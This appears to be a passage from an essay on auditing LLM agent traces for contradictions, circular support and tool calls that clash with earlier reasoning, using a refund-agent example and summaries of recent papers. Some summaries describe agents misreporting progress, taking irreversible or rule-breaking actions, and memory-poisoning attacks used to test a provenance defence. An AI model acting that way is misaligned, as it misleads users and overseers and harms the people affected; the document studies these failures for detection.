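| Broken | Intact | True | False | True |
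| Broken | Broken | True | False | False |

Claims 2 and 3 are both true in the first row, claims 1 and 2 in the second, and claims 1 and 3 in the third, but no row makes all three true. A program that compared the agent's claims two at a time would therefore find no contradiction in the trace, even if it judged every pair correctly.

Checking a whole set of commitments is much harder than comparing them in pairs. Thirty commitments form only 435 pairs. The table has four rows because there are two yes-or-no facts, and each further fact doubles the number of rows. With 20 facts there are about a million rows, and with 50 about 10¹⁵. Computer scientists call the problem of checking whether a whole set can be true together the satisfiability problem. It is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most experts believe that none exists.

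These figures describe the worst case. Modern solvers often handle thousands of facts quickly, and some forms of reasoning are easy to check at any length. If all the agent's commitments are simple facts and rules of the form "if A, then B", a program can apply the rules repeatedly and check whether they lead to something the agent has denied. For a trace with a few dozen commitments, translating English sentences into formal statements without changing their meaning is usually harder than checking those statements for contradictions.

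Finding which claims cause a contradiction takes extra work. A judge can look for a minimal inconsistent set, a contradictory set of claims that becomes consistent if any one is removed. The three claims about the lamp and shade form such a set. An auditor could then recheck only the complaint, the photograph and the report, and ignore the rest of the trace.

### Can it be reasonable to hold inconsistent beliefs?

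Two famous puzzles suggest that a reasonable person can have beliefs that cannot all be true. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagines an author who has written a book of many assertions, s₁ to sₙ, and believes every one. She has written books before, and readers have always found mistakes in them. So she writes in the preface that this book must contain mistakes too. She now believes s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, and also

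¬(s₁ & s₂ & … & sₙ)

which means that at least one of them is false. These beliefs are inconsistent, and she can see that they are. Yet she has good grounds for each assertion, and she'd be foolish to ignore her record of past errors.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox reaches a similar result with numbers. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) quotes Kyburg's 1970 version, in which a fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999, so if high probability is ever enough for accepting a claim, it is surely reasonable to accept that ticket 1 will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If it is always reasonable to join acceptable claims with "and", it is then reasonable to accept that no ticket will win, even though one will.

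Kyburg blamed the rule that anyone who accepts two claims must also accept the claim formed by joining them with "and". He joked that people who insist on this rule everywhere suffer from "conjunctivitis". He rejected the alternative of accepting only claims that are certain, because it would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Even without the rule, though, a person who accepts that each ticket will lose and that one will win has beliefs that can't all be true.

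In 1965 Makinson tentatively proposed that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not, and he admitted the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence that she must change some of them. He was therefore less willing to excuse her than his description of her suggests. By 2012 he was treating rational inconsistent belief as a real possibility and asking when it is tolerable.

Suppose a refund agent decides 100 cases in one run and ends its report with "at least one of these decisions is wrong". By the definition above, the trace contains a contradiction. But that statement is honest, and deleting it would make the report less useful.

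The size of the minimal inconsistent set helps distinguish this case from a real fault. Here the set has 101 members, and any 100 of them are consistent, so an auditor can't tell from the contradiction which decision to recheck. The lamp and shade contradiction involves only three claims, and the agent needs all of them to decide what to refund. No exact size makes a contradiction harmless, but a judge should report how many claims it involves and worry most about small sets that affect what the agent does.

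### Degrees of belief

A common reply to both puzzles is that belief comes in degrees. Suppose the refund agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of its 100 decisions being right, and the errors are independent. The probability that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the agent should assign about 0.63 to the claim that at least one is wrong. These probabilities are consistent with each other. The lottery also stops being puzzling, because each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and the chances add up to 1.

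On this view, an agent's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, but they don't have to be near 0 or 1. Someone who breaks those laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For instance, a person who is 60% confident that a parcel arrived on time and 60% confident that it arrived late would pay 60 cents for a bet on each outcome, where a winning bet pays $1. They would spend $1.20 and get back $1.

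Probabilities don't fully replace flat claims, though. Agents mostly write "the order qualifies" without a number, and they have to either issue a refund or not. They still need a rule for when a probability is high enough to act on, and the lottery paradox is a problem for any simple rule of this kind.

Probabilities can also clash between steps, and there the clash has a size. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, a paper he prepared for workshops at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, studies systems in which several models each answer part of a question. Every model may be consistent by itself while the combined answer breaks the laws of probability. He measures the problem with the compositional residual:

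ε* = ‖x − Π(x)‖

Here x is the system's combined list of probabilities, and Π(x) is the closest list that obeys the laws of probability and the known logical relations between the questions. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Kotawala makes each model's own probabilities coherent before combining them, so any remaining distance comes from the combination.

Suppose one component of the refund system reads the courier's log and gives 0.9 to "the order is within the 30 days". Another reads the customer's emails and gives 0.3 to "the order is outside the 30 days". Exactly one of these must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. The nearest coherent pair comes from taking half of the excess off each, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. The residual is

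ε* = √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

A pair of 0.6 and 0.6 has the same residual because it has the same excess. A flat contradiction, where each claim has a probability of 1, has a residual of about 0.71.

If the true probabilities satisfy the logical relations, replacing x with Π(x) is guaranteed to reduce the squared error by at least the square of the residual. For example, if the right probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, the squared error would drop from 0.04 to 0.02. But the gain can be trivial. If the order was in fact outside the 30 days, the squared error would fall only from 1.30 to 1.28, and the system would still give the wrong answer a high probability.

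Kotawala also proves that, if a system takes each answer from a single component, consistency within each component guarantees a coherent combined answer only when no logical relation connects the questions of different components. Averaging the components' answers would avoid this problem if every component gave coherent answers to every question, but it would take many more calls.

Kotawala randomly assigned linked forecasting questions to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Across 1,876 combinations, the residual was above zero for 94% of sets of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, 66% of pairs of a claim and its negation, 43% of combinations linked by "or", and 33% of those linked by "and". With a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8% of the sets of exclusive outcomes had a positive residual, but the average size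 fell from 0.118 to 0.072. Many of these residuals were tiny, and only 43% of the stronger panel's exceeded 0.05.

The high rates occurred mainly in systems that combined isolated answers without checking them. In one test, Kotawala gave each model the other possible outcomes, the other models' answers, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. The average residual fell from 0.519 to 0.298. In another test, a reasoning model could question the others repeatedly and then submit the final answer itself. It produced no positive residuals in 200 attempts, but needed about 6.7 calls per question.

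The residual can't yet be used on an ordinary trace, because someone has to list the logical relations between the questions first. Kotawala leaves open how to extract these relations from free-form reasoning. Programs that compare pairs of claims could help, but they would miss contradictions like the one among the three claims about the lamp and shade.

### How well models notice contradictions

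*Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) defines self-contradictory reasoning broadly, as reasoning that does not support the model's answer. The definition covers correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, wrong reasoning followed by a correct answer, and reasoning whose steps contradict each other. Only the last is always a contradiction in the sense used here. Wrong reasoning followed by a correct answer, for example, may contain no incompatible statements.

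One study used short questions about pronouns. In one, a cleaner gets mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt", and the model has to say who "she" is. The model first wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, then concluded that "she" was the cleaner. Such contradictions between steps made up 0% to 21% of the self-contradictory cases, depending on the model and the dataset. For most combinations of model and dataset, the most common fault was assuming the answer in the premises.

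Liu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to detect self-contradictory reasoning, giving it a definition and six examples for each kind of fault. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that get flagged. GPT-4 scored 52.2% on GPT-3.5's answers to questions that went against gender stereotypes. Four computer science students who judged a sample of 150 averaged 66.7%, which suggests that even people find the broad category hard to apply.

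GPT-4 did much worse when scored only on contradictions between steps, with F1 ranging from 3% to 28%. Some of these figures are based on only one or a few real cases, while the 28% comes from the largest group, which has about 34. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current judges perform.

A newer paper, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026), shows how much the set-up of such experiments matters. It tested 16 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on rules built from meaningless names. In its contradiction test, a fact X₀ starts a chain of five rules: if X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂, and so on to X₅. Another line states that X₂ is false, although the chain implies that it is true. The prompt also contains irrelevant rules. The models must say whether X₅ is "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only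 "Indeterminate" counts as correct.

Islam and colleagues expected the five small instruction-tuned models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.3 8B) to answer briefly without long reasoning. All five scored zero in 40 trials each. Two larger instruction-tuned models had 320 trials each. Gemma 3 27B got none right, and Mistral Small 3.2 24B got one. Most of their answers were "True". All seven models had answered perfectly when a chain of 128 rules contained no contradiction.

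A model that scored zero here may still have noticed the conflict. The prompt never tells the model to answer "Indeterminate" when the rules conflict. "True" is defensible, because X₅ follows from the chain and, in classical logic, inconsistent premises entail any statement. "Indeterminate" was always the right answer in this test and never in the others, so a model that avoided the word would score zero even if it had no special weakness at finding contradictions. The instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) for their whole output, while those trained to reason at length had up to 8,192. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

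Islam and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, so their result doesn't show whether the strongest current systems would fail. Their test also put the contradiction in the prompt, whereas the refund agent has to notice when something it is about to write conflicts with something it wrote many steps earlier.

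## Conclusions that rest on themselves

A check for contradictions will pass any set of claims that agree with each other, even if nothing else supports them. Suppose the refund agent guesses that order 4417 is eligible, writes "customer eligible" in its notes, and ten steps later approves the refund because of that note. The claims are consistent, but the agent never looked at the order record, so its only basis for approving the refund is its own earlier guess.

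### The support graph

A judge can find circular support by drawing the trace as a graph. Each claim is a node, and an arrow runs from each reason to whatever the agent uses it to support. Some nodes are evidence from outside the agent's reasoning, such as a tool result, a customer's message or the operator's instructions. Support for a claim is circular when the agent gives reasons for it but no path leads from evidence to the claim. A bare guess has no such path either, but it isn't circular because the agent gives no reasons for it.

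The nodes have to be claims rather than steps. A step can cite only what came before it, so arrows between steps always run forward and cannot form a circle. In the example, "eligible" at step 2 leads to the note at step 3, which leads to "eligible" at step 13. The circle appears only when the judge identifies steps 2 and 13 as the same claim. Checking step 13 only against its premises would miss the circle.

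### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) formalizes this idea in a program that records the reasons for a reasoning system's beliefs and updates the beliefs when the reasons change. Each node represents a possible belief and has one or more justifications, which are sets of other nodes that together support it. The program labels a node "in" if the system should currently believe it and "out" otherwise. A node can be "in" only if its support is well-founded, meaning that a non-circular proof leads to it from the system's premises.

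Beck (2017) states the condition as an ordering. It must be possible to list the in nodes so that each one is either a premise or has a justification made up entirely of nodes earlier in the list. (Doyle also allowed justifications that hold only while some other node is out, for defaults like "eligible unless it was a gift card". The example here doesn't need them.)

Take five nodes from the refund case, treating today's date as given:

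| Node | Justifications | Label with the record | Label without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order 4417 arrived on 3 March | Premise, from the order record | In | Out |
| 2. The shop refunds within 30 days | Premise, from the shop's policy | In | In |
| 3. The order is eligible | {1, 2} or {4} | In | Out |
| 4. The note "customer eligible" is correct | {3} | In | Out |
| 5. The shop owes the customer $80 | {3} | In | Out |

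The labeling procedure starts with only the accepted premises labeled "in". It then labels a node "in" if the node has a justification whose members are all in, and repeats this step until nothing changes. With the record available, nodes 1 and 2 start in. They bring in node 3, which brings in nodes 4 and 5. Nodes 3 and 4 support each other, but this circle is harmless because the record and the rule also support node 3.

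Now suppose the agent discovers that the record was for order 4471 and withdraws node 1. Only node 2 starts in. Node 3 needs either nodes 1 and 2 together or node 4, but node 1 is out and node 4 depends on node 3. No other node can come in, so the agent has no basis for a refund until it looks up the right order. An arrow still runs from the rule to the verdict, but the rule alone doesn't justify the verdict. A path from evidence therefore counts only if every step along it has a complete justification.

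A weaker test would require only that every node labelled in has a justification whose members are in, and that every node labelled out lacks one. With the record withdrawn, two labellings pass. Only node 2 is in under the first, while nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5 are in under the second because nodes 3 and 4 support each other. The weaker test therefore doesn't determine whether the agent should pay. Beck's condition rules out the second labelling, since nodes 3 and 4 would each have to come before the other in the list.

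Doyle's program received its justifications in a formal language, but a judge reading an LLM's trace has to infer them from prose. If the judge misses a link between a claim and its support, a well-supported claim can look circular.

### Why a valid argument can give no reason

"The order is eligible, therefore the order is eligible" is a valid argument. An argument is valid when its conclusion can't be false while its premises are true, and here the premise and the conclusion are the same statement. Yet the argument gives nobody a reason to believe that the order is eligible, because a person would have to believe that already to accept the premise.

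The premises of a valid argument always guarantee its conclusion, but the argument is circular only if someone would need grounds for the conclusion before they could have grounds for the premises. The agent can learn the 30-day rule from the policy and the date from the record before it has any view about eligibility, so concluding "eligible" from them is not circular. Using "eligible" as a premise would be circular, because the agent would already need grounds for the conclusion.

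### Foundationalism and coherentism

Doyle's condition fits foundationalism, the view that justified beliefs ultimately rest on some beliefs that don't need support from others, such as beliefs about what one sees. Coherentists reject this view. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour argued that the usual objection to circular support assumes that justification passes in a line from one belief to the next. On his view, a system of beliefs is justified by how well it fits together, and a single belief is justified by belonging to that system.

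An obvious objection to coherentism is that a good novel can be coherent without being true. BonJour replied with an observation requirement, under which the system must include a variety of beliefs that arise spontaneously, as in perception, rather than by inference, and must treat them as likely to be true. He later gave up coherentism for foundationalism.

The two views disagree less about a refund agent than one might expect. Suppose a photograph shows a dented box, the courier's log mentions an accident, and the customer says the lamp rattles. Each report makes the others easier to believe, and this mutual support shouldn't be dismissed as circular. But each report also came from outside the agent. The verdict and the note in the refund case have no outside input, so BonJour's requirement gives no more reason to trust them than Doyle's does.

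In *Circularity*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that finding a circle is only the first step in assessing it. Some circles are failed or unfinished arguments. Others, including the relations of support in a mature science, belong to a structure whose content is uniquely defined and free of contradiction. Uniqueness is a useful test for the agent's reasoning too. After the agent withdraws the record, the circle between the verdict and the note is consistent with either believing the verdict or not believing it, so it can't settle which is right.

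### When a circular-looking argument carries weight

An argument's form may not show whether its circularity is a flaw. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, point out that circular arguments have the same structure as widely accepted arguments, and conclude that the usual bad examples are weak because of their content. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), they use probability theory to explain why arguments of the same form can differ in strength.

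For example, a customer says that the courier left a parcel in the rain, and sends a photograph of a dark patch on the box. The agent writes, "The patch is water, because the parcel was in the rain. The parcel was in the rain, because the patch is water." This sounds circular, but the photograph supplies real information. Suppose the agent gave the rain story a probability of 0.3 before seeing it. Suppose also that such a patch would appear 60% of the time if the parcel had been in the rain and 10% of the time otherwise. Then

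P(rain | patch) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72.

The agent may reasonably use the rain story to interpret the patch and the patch to support the rain story, but it can count the patch as evidence only once. If it treats "the patch is water" as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, the same calculation raises its confidence in the rain story from 0.72 to about 0.94, although it has learned nothing new.

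The note "customer eligible" is weaker evidence. Once the agent had reached its verdict, it would have written the note whether or not the order was eligible, so reading the note should leave the probability of eligibility unchanged. A judge will rarely have exact probabilities, but can still ask whether the supposed evidence would probably have looked different if the claim had been false.

### Memory, sub-agents and self-written tests

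An agent's memory makes circular support hard to see because a note the agent reads from a file comes back as a tool result, in the same form as an order record. A judge who counts every tool result as evidence will mark the note as support for the verdict and find nothing wrong. To catch the circularity, the judge has to trace the note back to the step that produced it, which may be in a different run.

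An agent can use its own earlier note as evidence, but the note adds no support beyond what the agent had when it wrote it. If the agent read the order record on Monday and wrote down "eligible", it can rely on the note on Tuesday without opening the record again. But if the agent was guessing on Monday, the verdict is still a guess on Tuesday, even if the agent cites the note.

Harman objected to theories that require people to keep track of their reasons, because people usually forget why they came to believe something and can't be expected to give up all those beliefs. This objection applies less to an agent with a full trace, which can look back at its reasons. It applies again when a system shortens the agent's history into a summary that keeps the conclusions and drops the reasons.

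Sub-agents, which work on parts of a task for another agent, can create a similar problem. Suppose one reads in the courier's email that the parcel arrived on 3 March, and another reads the order record, which the shop's software filled in from the same email. If the main agent then writes that two independent sources confirm the date, it has counted one source twice and made the date seem more certain than it is. This isn't circular support by the definition above, because the date has outside support. The support would be fully circular if both sub-agents had instead read the main agent's own note.

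Code written by an agent can pass the agent's own test and still be wrong. Suppose a shop stores dates with the day first, so "02/03/2026" means 2 March, but the agent assumes the month comes first. It writes a function to count the days since delivery, and a test that expects 45 for that date on 20 March. The function returns 45 and the test passes, although only 18 days have passed. The result is evidence that the function does what the agent intended, but not that the agent read the date correctly, because the code and the expected answer came from the same assumption. A test that used a delivery date the customer had confirmed could have exposed the error.

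Psychologists worry about a similar practice, in which researchers select data because they fit a hypothesis and then use the same data to test it. Hahn (2011), in *The problem of circularity in evidence, argument, and explanation*, reviews recent accusations of circularity in psychology and asks whether circularity is really the underlying problem. The same question applies to the agent's test, since calling it circular doesn't identify which claim lacks support.

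### Tracing evidence to its source

One way to prevent such mistakes is to check where evidence came from before an agent can store a conclusion. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that does this in three stages. A language model first extracts a claim from a message or tool result, along with the passages that support it and a proposed change to the agent's stored commitments. The system then verifies the evidence and decides whether to commit the change.

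The verification stage checks details such as document and tool identifiers, the sender, timestamps, signatures and where a memory came from. It traces each apparent source to its "provenance root", the origin of the information. Several sources that share a root count as one dependency, so the courier's email and the order record in the refund case would count once. If the details are missing or conflict, the system marks the origin as unknown and requires verification before any important change to the agent's memory.

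To commit a change, the system must be able to trace the evidence, and the evidence must reach a minimum quality. It also limits how far a commitment can move in one update:

B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r)

B is the largest permitted change. Q is the quality of the evidence, from 0 to 1, and combines verified support, the reliability and independence of the sources, and consistency. The agent's uncertainty about the claim is u, the risk that the message is manipulative is r, and η sets the overall scale. With η = 1, u = 0.2 and r = 0.1, B is about 0.65 for evidence of quality 0.9 and about 0.22 for evidence of quality 0.3. The system also keeps a history of each commitment, so that many small updates can't add up to more confidence than the evidence warrants.

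Li and colleagues tested the system over four rounds with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The 240 attack cases included sources with related roots, repeated persuasion from one root, gradual changes of meaning by a trusted source, and commitments that grew beyond the evidence. The results were:

| Defence | Unsafe updates committed, out of 240 | Legitimate updates wrongly blocked, out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
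| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified roots | 24 | 0 |
| Provenance classifier | 20 | 10 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |
| Full system without the checks on shared roots and accumulated commitment | 74 | 0 |

The last row suggests that the two checks account for most of the method's effect. But the researchers removed them together, so the test doesn't show how much the check on shared roots contributed. They also wrote the attacks to include the patterns that the checks look for, and they leave forged provenance and corrupted registries to future tests. Anyone whose agent keeps plain-text notes without recording where they came from would have to start recording that before using this method.

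Accurate provenance can't show that a source is right. If the courier logged the wrong date, the system would correctly trace that date to the courier and could still commit it.

### Loops of repeated text

AI researchers also use "circular reasoning" for a failure in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a self-reinforcing trap in which generated text "acts as a logical premise for its own recurrence". The word "premise" is misleading here, because earlier text can cause a model to repeat it without being a reason to believe anything.

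To study these loops, Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method of successive approximation. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about who is telling the truth, path planning and logical paradoxes. The researchers instruct the model to write out every step.

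The researchers counted two types of loop. In a numerical loop, a digit or group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total, which is longer than any of the problems requires. In a statement loop, the model repeats a sentence or group of sentences. On LoopBench, numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, at rates from 4.4% to 29.9%. Statement loops occurred mainly in open models trained to reason at length, at rates from 4.3% to 44.9%, while no base or instruction-tuned model exceeded 2.9%.

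LoopBench is designed to provoke loops, so its rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, no model looped more than 10% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, was among the models least prone to looping. In its thinking mode, it looped on 4.7% of LoopBench problems, and almost all of those loops were numerical.

Duan and colleagues found that the model began repeating meaning before it repeated wording. They grouped the model's internal states, one per sentence, into 200 clusters and tracked the order in which the model moved between them. Before a statement loop, the model began to cycle through the same few clusters while still writing different sentences. Many of these sentences began with words like "but" and "wait", as the model repeatedly tried to get past a point where it was stuck.

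The researchers used this pattern to predict loops. Their detector gives each sentence a score xᵢ for how closely its internal state resembles a loop, then keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score for normal text. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the wording repeated, on average about 37 to 51 sentences earlier. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers. The researchers call that rate low, but it would waste a lot of sound work if each alarm stopped the run.

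They attribute the persistence of loops to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it generates the next one. They found that attention follows a "V-shaped" pattern, falling mostly on the very first and most recent tokens. Once the recent text is repetitive, the model attends mainly to repetition, which makes further repetition more likely. This explanation is plausible, but the attention measurements are correlational, so more attention to repeated text could partly be a result of the loop rather than its cause. The measurements also come mainly from two model families.

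A loop and circular support can occur separately or together:

| What the agent does | Does it loop? | Is the support circular? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same digits for thousands of tokens | Yes | No, it offers no reason for a claim |
| Cites its own guess from its notes once | No | Yes |
| Repeats "eligible, so a refund is due, so eligible" until it runs out of space | Yes | Yes |
| Opens the order record again and recounts the days | No | No |

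A loop is also circular support when the agent treats the repetition as a reason, for example by writing that it must be right because it has reached the same verdict five times. An agent that switches back and forth between "eligible" and "not eligible" may also be looping, but its changes of verdict need a separate assessment.

When the agent rereads the order record, it may state its conclusion in the same words as before. Rereading is still a check, because the record could have shown a different date from the one the agent remembered. It can catch a misreading or a miscount, but not an error in the record itself. To catch such an error, the agent would need a source that doesn't depend on the record, such as a delivery photograph with its own date.

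## Tool calls that conflict with earlier steps

An agent can reason correctly and then make a tool call that conflicts with its reasoning. For example, the refund agent may find that it owes the customer $80 and then send $800. The call "refund $800 on order 4417" is an instruction to the shop's software and is neither true nor false, so the conflict isn't a contradiction between two claims.

### How an act can conflict with a belief or plan

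A tool call can conflict with earlier steps because it carries out an intention. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which settle some questions and leave others for later. Once the refund agent plans to pay, it can stop considering whether to pay but still has to work out how.

According to Bratman, a person's plans must be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs. They must also have means-end coherence, which means the person must fill in each plan with whatever steps they believe it now requires. The agent that decided on a goodwill refund but never planned to call the refund tool had consistent plans, but they lacked means-end coherence.

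Because of the word "now", the agent is still coherent at step 5 of the original trace, where it has planned a refund and hasn't yet called the tool but still has time to. It would become incoherent if it wrote its final answer without making the call. A later essay, *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), lists stability over time alongside consistency and means-end coherence. Stability raises the separate question of when an agent may drop a plan.

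To find conflicting calls in a trace, a judge can treat each call as a plan to do what the call does. The call conflicts with another plan if the agent can't carry out both. It conflicts with a belief if the call couldn't achieve its purpose assuming that belief is true. Plans leave some details open, and a call can fill these in without creating a conflict. For example, if the agent planned only to "refund the customer", a call that sends the money to the original card is consistent with that plan.

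Some philosophers think the demands on plans are really demands on beliefs. Brunero explains in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* that this view is appealing because intentions seem to involve beliefs. If planning to pay $80 involves believing that one will pay $80, an agent that also plans to pay nothing has contradictory beliefs, and a judge could use the ordinary test for contradictions. The approach works less well for omissions. An agent that expects to pay, knows that paying requires a call, and never plans to make the call has failed to draw a conclusion but hasn't contradicted itself.

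Other philosophers argue that inconsistent intentions can be rational. Suppose the agent submits a refund through two payment systems, either of which might fail, and knows that the shop will accept only one. It intends two things that can't both happen, but this may be a sensible precaution. A judge should check whether one call is a backup for the other before reporting that they conflict.

### Four types of conflict

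| Type of conflict | What the agent has settled | What it then calls |
|---|---|---|
| The call opposes the conclusion | Order 4417 is ineligible, so the shop should refuse | A refund of $80 on order 4417 |
| An argument differs from an established value | The shop owes $80 on order 4417 | A refund of $800, or a refund on order 4471 |
| A known precondition is unmet | Refunds above $50 need a manager's approval, and no approval has arrived | A refund of $80 |
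| A failed call is repeated unchanged | The tool rejects order numbers without the prefix "UK" | The same call, still without the prefix |

The call conflicts with the agent's plan in the first two rows, and with its belief about what has to happen first in the third. The repeated call is a failure of means-end coherence, because the agent uses a means it believes won't work.

*Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) uses a judge model to label the actions of travel-planning agents with similar categories. An action has an "incorrect target" if, for example, the agent's thought is to go to place A but it searches for place B. Other labels cover unmet preconditions, repeated actions when nothing has changed, and not making a final plan despite having all the information for it. The last of these is another failure of means-end coherence.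 The judge prompt from Bi and colleagues also has a category for "hallucinated progress", which would apply to a refund agent that told the customer the money was on its way without having called the tool.

Identifying these conflicts requires comparing a tool call with the agent's own commitments. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) instead compares calls with the user's request. In one example, a user asks the agent to request $30, and the agent proposes a tool that transfers money away from the user. If the agent had understood "request" to mean "send", the call would fit its plan, and the fault would be a misunderstanding. The paper also counts tool-call arguments with no basis as misaligned. If an agent enters a price of $60 without ever having established one, the call is unsupported but doesn't conflict with an earlier step.

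Whether a call conflicts with an earlier step also depends on the order of events. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. Some agents took an irreversible action before recognising the reason not to, for example by cancelling a flight and then discovering that no suitable replacement existed. If the refund agent paid $80 and then found a manager's instruction to hold the payment, it would have failed to check first, but the call wouldn't conflict with anything it had already accepted.

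### Acting on an unmet precondition

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule that depends on a changing condition. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. The agent saw the state of every lock at the start. During the run, a background job switched the lock on a randomly chosen file and reported which file it was, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the history.

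When Qwen3-8B wrote commands without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

Moving a locked file doesn't prove incoherence, because the agent may never have worked out that the file was locked. Mouseli and Moayedi looked more closely at 75 cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later announcement meant that it was now locked. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 cases. When the researchers removed its notes, it did so in only 10, so the outdated notes had made it more likely to move a locked file. With its notes and new reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases. Each time it had wrongly concluded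 that the file was unlocked, so the move was consistent with its reasoning.

In all 21 cases, the same file's lock had also changed earlier in the run, which suggested the agent was confusing two announcements. Numbering the announcements and telling the agent each was a separate event cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13 in a repeat of the test.

### Repeating a call that has failed

Agents often repeat a call that has just failed. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) counted the tasks on which an agent repeated a call with the same arguments. Agents based on Gemini-3-Flash that planned one step at a time did this on 30% to 45% of tasks from two question-answering benchmarks. When they planned the whole sequence in advance, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%.

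A failed tool call can make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gave small language models a choice of four actions and found that the probability of the one that would fail rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. This is probably because the failed call is now in the context, and language models tend to copy from their context. Deleting the call doesn't solve the problem, because a model that always picks the most probable output will make the same call again when given the same context. The context has to change in some way other than by adding the failed call.

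But repeating a call isn't always a mistake. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) divides errors into three kinds. A fixable error identifies a value that the agent should correct before calling again. An unrecoverable error, such as denied permission, means the agent should stop and tell the user. An ambiguous error, such as a missing file, has no single correct response. The agent should repeat the same call only when it is safe to do so. If the refund tool times out, for example, the payment may have gone through, and a second call could pay the customer twice. The agent should check the order before retrying.

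Whether repeating a failed call is incoherent depends on what the agent has accepted about the failure. If it writes that the tool will reject the order number and then sends the same number, the call conflicts with that claim. If it ignores the error message, it has neglected evidence rather than contradicted itself. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tested agents that had already repeated an ineffective action three or six times and found that some continued without any awareness of repeating it.

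### Poker hands and stated decisions

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, distinguished between an agent reaching a decision that doesn't follow from its reasoning and an agent doing something other than what it decided. Wang tested both with language models playing Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players can fold (give up the hand), check (pass without betting), call (match a bet) or raise (bet more).

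To compare decisions with actions, Wang told the models to state their decision on a labelled line and then give the action in a format that the game could read. He also tried to identify the decision without the label, using a program that searched the reasoning for phrases like "should raise" or "best to call". The two methods gave very different rates of disagreement between decision and action:

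| Model | Decision guessed from free text | Decision read from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few readable cases | 1.4% |

The higher figures come mostly from the program misreading responses. It failed to find a decision in about half of Haiku's responses, and when a player mentioned two actions, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", it often picked the wrong one. A judge that treats every action mentioned in a trace as a commitment would make the same mistake.

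The low figures come from an easy test, though, because the model repeats its decision in another format almost immediately after stating it. They don't measure whether an agent will still follow a decision it made 20 steps earlier. DeepSeek-Reasoner also gave the label in only 62% of its responses.

Wang tested whether decisions followed from reasoning by having the models write down four things before acting: equity, pot odds, a rule and a decision. Equity is the player's estimated share of the pot, roughly its chance of winning. Pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the pot after the call. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

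In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. Pot odds of 0.167 would arise if a player had to pay 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50, since 10 / (50 + 10) ≈ 0.167. If there were no further betting, a call would gain 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average, so Haiku was right that calling was profitable. But the rule required a raise, because

0.42 > 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217.

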